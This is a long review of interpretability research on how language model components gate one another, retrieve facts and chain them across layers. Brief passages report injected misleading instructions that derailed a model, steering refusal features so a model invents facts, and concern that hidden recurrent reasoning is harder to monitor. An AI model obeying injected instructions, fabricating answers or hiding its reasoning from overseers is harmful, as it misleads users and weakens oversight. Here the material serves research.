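Components can also switch others off. The standard example is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model but reports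 an accuracy of about 80%, probably because it applied a stricter standard.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Three of the classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They read from the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred, and where.
- Inhibition heads act at the end of the sentence. They read this signal from the second "John" and add a signal of their own to the stream.
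- Name-mover heads also act at the end. They copy whichever name they read from, and the inhibition signal turns them away from both occurrences of "John", which leaves "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested the link between the last two classes with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one component's output only along its direct route to another. They took the four inhibition heads' output on a sentence with unrelated names and passed it only to the name movers. The name movers then read more from the first "John" and less from "Mary".

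The inhibition signal carries both the repeated name and its position, but the position has the larger effect. Some of that information comes from induction heads, which here signal where a name occurred instead of predicting the next word. One component can therefore belong to several subroutines and have a different function in each.

To test how much of the behaviour the circuit explains, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The 26 remaining heads preserved 87% of the model's usual gap between the scores of the two names. They still relied on GPT-2's feed-forward layers, which the experiment left intact. Removing all of those layers after the first makes the model unable to perform the task.

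If the circuit finds the right name by avoiding the repeated one, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead.

#### A selector with one dimension

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the inhibition signal in the weights. A head in GPT-2 Small can pass along at most 64 independent directions, so singular value decomposition splits its OV matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They calculated how strongly each component's writing direction connects to the weights that determine where a name-mover head reads.

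In each inhibition head, one or two components stood out. The strongest component of one head was five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting one of these components usually reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, but it made little difference for one of the four inhibition heads.

Merullo and colleagues then replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a chosen multiple of one component's writing vector. A positive multiple made the name mover avoid one of the two name positions, and a negative multiple made it avoid the other, regardless of which names were there. The signal, which is a single number, is therefore closer to "avoid the first name" than to "avoid John".

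This is one of the clearest cases of gating found in a language model, because one quantity sets how much of each name passes through a later head. That quantity doesn't fully control the answer. When Merullo and colleagues copied these signals between nearly identical prompts, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by 97.5% on average, but the answer switched to the other name only 35% of the time.

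The same signal is involved in a harder task, where a prompt lists some objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. GPT-2 Small gets worse at this as the list grows. One component could direct the name mover only to the first or last object, but three components together could select objects in the middle. The three-dimensional space of possible signals divides into regions, one for each position in the list. With around nine or ten objects, the regions become small and begin to break up.

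When Merullo and colleagues set the signal to suit the position of the right answer, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. This method can't be used to repair the model because the experimenters had to know the right answer's position, but the results suggest that later heads can respond to a finer selection than earlier heads normally provide.

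On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are active mainly in lists and other places where a writer would avoid repetition, which is a recognisable trigger. Merullo and colleagues found no similarly narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads, so the clearest known case of one component activating another may use a broader signal.

### Heads that idle on the first token

An attention head must always attend to something, so many heads, including induction heads, attend to the first token when they have nothing to contribute. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) examines how this dormant state develops and when heads leave it. Some newer architectures instead give each head an explicit gate.

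The first experiment used a one-layer transformer and an artificial language of 64 characters. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, the language repeated the character before the trigger. The trained model's single attention head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and to the first token elsewhere. Removing the head disrupted the repetitions but did not affect the other predictions.

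Guo and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 2 7B. In layer 16 they found a head that is active on code from GitHub but attends mainly to the first token in Wikipedia articles. When they set the head's output to zero, the model became much worse at predicting the code but hardly any worse at predicting the articles.

This is good evidence for both selectivity and triggering, because the recording and the ablation give consistent results. However, the researchers chose this head because its trigger is easy to describe. They report that many other heads also depend on context, though the conditions may be subtler for some of them.

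Some earlier component presumably activates the head by signalling that the text is code, but Guo and colleagues did not identify one. They did find that earlier layers can create the resting state. In a small model with several layers, the first layer gives the first token an unusually large vector. When they removed that layer's contribution, heads in the next attention layer stopped resting their attention on that token.

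Idling may be very common. At one layer of OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, the heads gave an average of more than 90% of their attention to the first token and the full stops. That figure comes from one short test about the weather in summer and winter, so it doesn't show how many heads idle on longer and more varied text.

### Refusing by default

The heads described so far copy or select text already in the prompt. Suppression also affects whether a model tries to recall a fact at all. In 2025, Anthropic traced this in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each feature influences others. In a conversation, features that mark the assistant's turn activate features for being unable to answer, and features that respond to names in general activate features for an unknown name. The "unable to answer" and "unknown name" features are both on by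 default, and features for familiar people and things suppress them.

Under this arrangement, the model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because his name switches off a refusal. By intervening on these features, Anthropic could make the model answer questions it lacked the information for, or refuse questions it could have answered. Anthropic also found some evidence that the mechanism had caused a real error. When asked for a paper by a particular researcher, the model apparently recognised the name, suppressed the refusal and invented an answer.

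Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they searched sparse autoencoders for features that fired on one group but not the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature fires on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature fires on the invented titles *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". Features that made this distinction for all four kinds of entity were most common in the middle layers.

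To test whether the features affect refusal, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction to the stream made the model refuse almost every time. In a separate example, it also refused to give LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common, and the model invented a career and a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player.

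These additions were about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, so they could have effects that the natural signal doesn't. A second intervention avoids this problem by altering every matrix that writes to the stream so that none can write in the "unknown" direction. When Ferrando and colleagues did this, the model refused far less often, so it uses this direction when it declines to answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

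The "unknown" direction also makes attention heads in later layers read less from the entity's name. These heads normally carry facts about the subject to the end of the prompt, as Geva and colleagues had found in other models. This is the most direct evidence that one learned part of a model can gate the retrieval of stored facts. The gate is coarse, though, because it affects only whether the model looks up anything about Wilson Brown, not which fact it looks up.

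Finding a feature that represents a condition doesn't show that the feature triggers the appropriate response. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* tested models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights on impossible questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. A single direction in the residual stream separated the impossible questions from the answerable ones, but the models often answered the impossible ones anyway. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between that direction and the pathways that lead to refusal.

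### Moving a request from one prompt to another

If part of the context selects which routine runs, transplanting that part into another prompt should change the routine. Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested this in *Look Before You Leap* on 18 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 70B. They built ORION, 15 sets of retrieval tasks in six domains: answering questions about a story, translation, recalling facts, tracking variables, continuing patterns and reading type hints in code. Each prompt combines a context with a request, and every request in a set makes sense with every context in that set.

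Suppose one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while another tells a story set in Paris and asks for the main character, Bob. Variengien and Winsor saved the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt and copied it into the same layer of a run on the second. In Pythia 2.8B, the result depended on which layer they used.

| Layer of the copied vector | Answer in the second run | Interpretation |
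|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | The transplant has no effect |
| 15 to 16 | Paris | The first request is applied to the second story |
| After 27 | Valencia | The first answer replaces the second |

The middle row is the most important because neither prompt has "Paris" as its answer, so the transplanted vector must carry the request for a city without the city itself. The later layers then apply this request to the story in the prompt that received the vector. With the vector from layer 15 or 16, Pythia gave this combined answer as reliably as it answers ordinary prompts.

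Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment on all 106 pairs of model and task where the model was already more than 70% accurate, and it worked in 98. Most of the failures came from large models on an abstract pattern-matching task. The transplant also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the vector seems to represent what the question means and not just how it is laid out.

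An intervention like this could push a model into a state that never occurs naturally. To check, Variengien and Winsor wrote prompts that actually combined the first request with the second story. In Pythia 2.8B, the late components behaved much the same on these prompts as they did under the intervention. Their attention and their effect on the output differed by less than 12%.

The transplant also protected models from misleading instructions hidden in a story. One such instruction reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy to 15.5%, and copying the request from a clean prompt restored it to 97.5%.

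At the level of whole layers, models first determine what is being requested and then use that to retrieve something. Individual components are much less orderly, because different heads supply the answer for different inputs even when the request is the same. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, some heads help to retrieve the name of the city when it is Cusco but contribute little when the same kind of story has another city.

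Such specialised heads resemble the small, selective routines of the hypothesis. But the model may have many overlapping routines for "find the city" rather than a single one, and their triggers may depend on details a reader would consider irrelevant. The case study covers one model and one type of task, and Variengien and Winsor call its findings preliminary. Each request in ORION is also for just one thing, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would combine two conditions.

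### Spare heads

Ablation can give a false impression of what a component does. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads from GPT-2 Small, the gap between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had compensated for the loss, an effect now usually called self-repair.

Path patching identified eight of these backup heads. Before the removal, four of them already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names about equally, one read mostly from the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subject of the sentence. So some of the backups had been doing something else, and their effect on the answer changed once the name movers were removed.

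Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Layer normalisation could also contribute, because removing a large vector from the residual stream makes the remaining ones larger after rescaling. A backup head could then gain influence even if its own output did not change.

Self-repair makes ablation understate a component's normal contribution. As a hypothetical example, suppose the name movers give "Mary" an advantage of 3 points, and the backups supply 2.8 when the name movers are missing. Ablating the name movers would then reduce the advantage by only 0.2 points. Path patching can recover the full 3 points because it measures a head's direct effect on the output, excluding compensation by later heads.

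Spares also make it harder to test selectivity by removing one component at a time, because a spare can take over and hide the effect of the removal. The Llama head that idles on Wikipedia was already attending to the first token before it was removed, which suggests that the head was contributing little there. When ablation is the only evidence, we can't rule out that a spare took over.

Redundancy also limits what a circuit can explain. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared the results. The results stayed close when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for the heads whose removal would make the results differ most, the difference reached 87% of the full model's original gap between the names. The circuit reproduces GPT-2's normal behavior on these sentences much better than it predicts GPT-2's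 behavior after heads are removed.

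## Whether one retrieved fact can trigger the next

Each request in ORION was for a single item. If context triggers retrieval, a fact that a lower layer retrieves should become context for higher layers and could trigger another retrieval there. Researchers usually test this with two-hop questions, where a hop is one lookup. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can go from Dallas to Texas, the bridge entity, and then from Texas to Austin. The model has to answer without writing any reasoning, so if it uses Texas, it does so inside the network.

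A model can answer a two-step question correctly without one retrieved fact triggering the next. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so a model could link the two cities directly, without retrieving Texas. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have read her name and "United States" in the same passages, or it may guess the United States because that is so often the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Another approach is to look for the bridge entity, such as Texas, inside the model and change it.

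### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group both promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut, so the answer didn't depend on the two-step route alone.

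The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group of features that promotes capitals, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed that group instead, Claude gave a completion that wasn't a capital.

They then took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. Claude answered "Sacramento". A direct link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so some later part of the model must have used the state to retrieve its capital. Features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, which suggests that this part of the model normally takes a US state as input.

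This is very close to what the hypothesis predicts for George Eliot and Nuneaton. But it is one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues present it as a success. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiment shows that a model can chain two retrievals, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### A bridge that appears too late

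In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied many more questions, in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. They generated 82,020 two-hop prompts from the database Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To remove shortcuts, they dropped a prompt if the model still gave the correct answer without part of it, for example if it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared prompts that the model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately.

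Researchers tested whether a vector represented John Lennon, the bridge entity in this example, by inserting it into an unrelated prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. At the word "Imagine", this revealed the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The final answer tended to appear in higher layers, at the last token of the prompt. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, for example, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 and the answer around layer 13 or 14 when the model was right.

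When Llama 3 8B was wrong, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later than when it was right. Biran and colleagues suggest that by then the remaining layers may not contain the fact the model needs next, which is the layer-order problem described earlier. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

A technique called back-patching tests the explanation more directly. The experimenters save the residual stream at one position in a higher layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the saved vector at the same position in a lower layer. The model can then use its lower layers a second time, with the results of the higher ones available. For 32 to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

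That range is an upper estimate of what back-patching could achieve, because the experimenters tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and with that many attempts, some answers may be right by luck. But most of the successes at the last token came from moving vectors from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) disputes that models consistently retrieve the bridge entity first and the answer second. In its experiments on relatively small models, knowledge from later hops could surface at the last token through shallow recall and influence the answer. It proposes that several recall signals of varying strength compete to determine the answer. Context would still trigger retrieval, but retrieval would depend less on one fact triggering the next.

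### Facts learned separately

Nobody can completely rule out that a model saw the start and the end of a chain of real-world facts together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always putting the two in separate documents. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included the two-hop question about the spouse's birthplace, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples.

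The models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was no better than chance. Llama and Qwen gave the correct city no more probability than a random city from the other answers. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse".

Layer order doesn't explain the failure. If facts ended up in random layers, the marriage would be in an earlier layer than the birthplace about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama on the marriages and only the higher layers on the birthplaces, but the model still failed. Versions with an extra training objective that rewarded them for representing the spouse internally also failed, partly because this didn't carry over to new couples.

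Two changes to the setup did help. One was putting both facts about a couple in the same training document, which let the fine-tuned model answer some two-hop questions correctly. The model may have done this without chaining the facts, because such documents teach it that "Russ" predicts "Showing", just as ordinary text can link Dallas to Austin.

The other change gives much better evidence. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B further, using only invented facts that led to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created that language. Llama's original training had covered Scala, but no text had connected its creator with a fictional person. Across 17 such sets of facts, Llama answered correctly about 20% of the time. It recalled the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it completed about three in ten of the chains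 it could have completed. The "curse" is therefore not a general law about transformers, although Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact makes so much difference.

Chains may fail because the model represents a name differently when it retrieves it than when it reads it. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce an internal vector that makes it output "Hay". But the lookup of Hay's birthplace learned to respond to the vector for "Hay" in the input, so retrieving the name may not trigger that lookup.

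Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found strong evidence for a version of this in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on made-up facts. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The network eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

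The network failed the two-hop questions even though it had formed a good representation of the bridge entity by layer 5. When it was asked for a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer by that layer, and a simple linear function described almost everything the upper layers did to it. The upper layers had learned to convert answers into output and had never needed to look up those facts. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the same single facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of words, the network improved substantially on those two-hop questions.

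A looped network, in which the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, generalised to all the types of two-hop question, including those that the ordinary network never learned. Any fact that the looped network can look up in its first pass through these weights is also available in the second.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how many two-hop answers transformers of different sizes can learn. Its results support the view that ordinary transformers need to learn each fact twice to answer directly, but only once if they write out the steps. Under the subroutine hypothesis, this means that a retrieved fact can trigger another retrieval only if training has stored a suitable entry in a later layer, with a key that matches the retrieved fact's internal form.

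### Two, three and more hops in recent models

Frontier models have become much better at using one retrieved fact to retrieve the next since 2024. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) built questions that pass through numbers, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Texts are unlikely to mention the start and end of such a chain together. Always guessing the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5% of the time.

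| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt tried | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which adds positions for the model to process but no information. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked an answer wrong if it came with any reasoning. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that unreported reasoning had significantly inflated Gemini's scores.

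Other tests by Greenblatt separate chaining from recall. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but Opus 4.5 rarely fails the individual lookups, so most of the loss must come from using one result to find another.

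Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a prompt with tables of all the facts it might need. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It therefore has enough layers for four steps if it can copy each result from the prompt. Copying may take fewer layers than recall, but the comparison suggests that without the tables, Opus 4.5 fails because it can't retrieve the right facts from its weights, rather than because it has too few layers.

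Even chaining facts from the prompt requires a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years stated in the input. Every model scored at least 99% when the prompt gave the year directly. When the models had to find it through one other person, only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Two-hop failures in small models therefore don't reliably predict what larger ones can do.

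OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further than the models in Greenblatt's table. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani (2026) asked it which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a city's airport is named after. Subramani described the city in four ways, and each row of the table adds a lookup to the row above.

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
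|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The test was informal, with 24 prompts repeated 20 to 50 times each. The lowest score is also weak evidence, because most surnames have between four and nine letters and a guess among the matching elements would score about as well. But all four questions have the same answer, so a habit of guessing one element can't explain why Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer.

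These results show that some language models can chain recalled facts in one pass. They do less to challenge the 2024 findings about mechanism, because accuracy still drops with each additional dependent step, and neither Greenblatt nor Subramani looked inside the models to see which bridge entities the models used.

### Starting again from the first layer

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes predicted that a fixed number of layers would limit this kind of process. People can find a better answer by thinking for longer, but if a transformer imitates only the first 100 milliseconds or so of the brain's search, he wrote, "then that's all you can ever get". He listed this as one of three serious obstacles to general intelligence.

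In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models to follow chains of two, three and four hops in a single pass. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and they give a theoretical reason why it must. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially. For large models, the number of layers is only a loose guide. Even GPT-4 rarely managed two lookups, although GPT-3 already had 96 layers, which might seem enough for dozens. In practice, the number of hops a large model can manage depends more on which facts its upper layers can look up, and better training can raise it.

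The prediction has failed as a limit on what a transformer can work out, because a model can write down intermediate results. Once the model has written "Texas", the word enters the network at the first layer as an ordinary token, so every layer that stores information about Texas can retrieve it, including layers that had already run when the model first identified the state. The word is also in the form that the lookup learned to recognise, which removes the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspect. Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% on Greenblatt's questions with written reasoning.

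Filler tokens also give the model more positions to work with, but they don't have this effect. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) compared filler with written reasoning in DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, on small systems of equations. With 25 dots after the question, the intermediate values appeared at the dots' positions, but earlier steps were still in lower layers, as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Dots spread a single pass through the layers over more positions, whereas writing a result starts a new pass. This could be why filler nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy on three-hop questions in Greenblatt's test but left its accuracy on four-hop questions near chance.

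*Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to make two internal hops for every step it writes could reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text.

A looped model can run its lower layers again without first outputting a token. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) covered reports that Astra works this way and the concern that its reasoning would become harder to read. Subramani thinks looping may explain Astra's results, since it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers and can pass back much more information than a single output token. Back-patching manually returned information to earlier layers, and Zhang and colleagues designed their looped network to do so.

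The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. If so, extra depth alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, though access to the same facts at several depths might. Looping also doesn't remove Byrnes's ceiling. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as adding ordinary layers does, so a model that loops a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth for each token.

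## Splitting a whole network into parts and counting those each input needs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers picked one behaviour, such as avoiding a repeated name or naming a state capital, and searched for the parts responsible. These experiments can show that an input needs certain parts, but not how many parts a typical input needs. Counting them requires first dividing the whole network into parts. Anthropic's researchers replaced the feed-forward layers with features that are easier to interpret, while the interpretability company Goodfire split the original weights into pieces.

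### Feed-forward layers rewritten as features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's main tool for this, the cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one feed-forward layer. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of layer ℓ is

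ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where a(1) lists the activations of the features that read from layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) holds what each of them writes to layer ℓ. A feature outputs exactly zero until its input passes a threshold. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real layer's output, and penalises features for being active.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position. With 10 million features, that is about one in 100,000, but this apparent selectivity partly reflects the number of features and the strength of the sparsity penalty, both of which the researchers choose.

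The imitation is also incomplete. When the largest transcoder took over from all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.)

To study a single prompt, the researchers build an attribution graph. They add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors at their original values, so that the input to each feature is a plain sum. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 0.8, which is a link in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

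The repaired model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt but may do so by a different mechanism, so the Dallas experiment also included interventions on Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of these checks are weaker evidence than they seem. When they change a feature, they hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer automatically match the graph. They put most weight on changes in the model's answer. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

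The frozen attention patterns are a serious gap for the claim about coupling. A graph can show what a head copied, but not why the head read from that position. In the sentence about Mary and John, it could show a head copying "Mary", but not the earlier heads that steered it away from "John". It would also miss the signal that a name is unknown, which makes later heads read less from that name.

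Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In their graph, the three letters traced back to the last three words of the name, but "National" had almost no influence. They suspect this word mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added this information to the graphs. A team at Fudan University has also extended the method to attention. Its graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B, presented in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, include units for pieces of attention alongside the transcoder features.

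The cross-layer design can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose that in the real model, A triggers B and B triggers C. A cross-layer transcoder can let A write C's output directly, which avoids the penalty for activating B, so the graph shows one step instead of two. This has happened in toy networks with known circuits, so a shallow graph is weak evidence that the model's own computation is shallow.

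### Dividing the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do without a replacement model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent has a reading vector V and a writing vector U. It takes the dot product of V with the incoming vector and outputs U multiplied by the result. For example, if V = (1, 0) and U = (0, 3), an input of (2, 5) gives a dot product of 2 and an output of (0, 6). A leftover matrix holds any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the true weights, and training keeps it small.

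A subcomponent resembles a neuron's key and value, but it belongs to a single matrix and has no activation function of its own. A subcomponent of the matrix that holds the keys can feed many neurons, and a subcomponent of an attention matrix can span several heads. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate parts that lie in superposition.

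A second network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent at each token position. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength. If the importance is 0, weakening or removing the subcomponent should not change the model's output. If it is 0.3, any strength between 0.3 and 1 should leave the output unchanged. Training penalises importance, which pushes the estimates down. It also penalises differences between the predictions of the original model and the weakened one, which stops the estimates from falling too far.

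The unimportant parts have to be removable in any combination. Suppose one part raises the score of "Paris" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the score, so both count as important. The rule also covers backup parts, which make single ablations misleading. If either of two parts is enough on its own, removing one is harmless but removing both isn't, so at least one must count as important.

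Bushnaq and colleagues use an example to explain why a part that is unimportant for a text must also be harmless when left on. Without this rule, any network could be made to look like a lookup table. For every training text, one could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text, and call it important there and unimportant everywhere else. Running only the important part would match the model's output on every training text, although the invented parts would have nothing to do with how the model works. The rule excludes these parts because leaving them on would disrupt the output on other texts.

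Nobody can try every combination. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tried random ones. Their method found the expected parts in several toy networks, all far smaller than a useful language model. (One was the compressed-computation network, whose real mechanism later turned out to be less clear than it had seemed, so that success is hard to interpret.)

The 2026 method adds an adversary that searches for the removals that damage the predictions most. The adversary can weaken each part only as far as that part's importance allows. Random removals would rarely include a harmful combination of a few specific parts among thousands.

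### 205 parts at each position

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, each with six heads and 3,072 neurons. The method allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each token position. The average per layer ranged from about 19 in layer 1 to 92 in layer 3.

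The next table compares the model's prediction error when different sets of subcomponents run. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same error.

| What runs | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
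| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With 98% of its parts switched off, the model has a loss of 2.94 and typically gives the correct next token about 20% less probability than the original does. That drop matters because a model learns quickly at first and slowly later, so most of its training goes into improvements of about this size.

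The middle of the table counts against the strict version of selectivity. Turning the supposedly unneeded parts back on at random strengths lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, and turning them fully on lowers it to 2.72. So the other 98% of the parts contribute to predictions, probably by a small amount each. The rival account of dense, distributed computation predicts contributions like these, but not that 2% of the parts would contribute so much.

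The adversary's results show a larger problem, which is that some combinations of "unimportant" parts are essential. The adversary could weaken parts only as far as their estimated importance allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it could push the model's predictions from the original ones, using a divergence that is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160, when the two sets of predictions had almost nothing in common.

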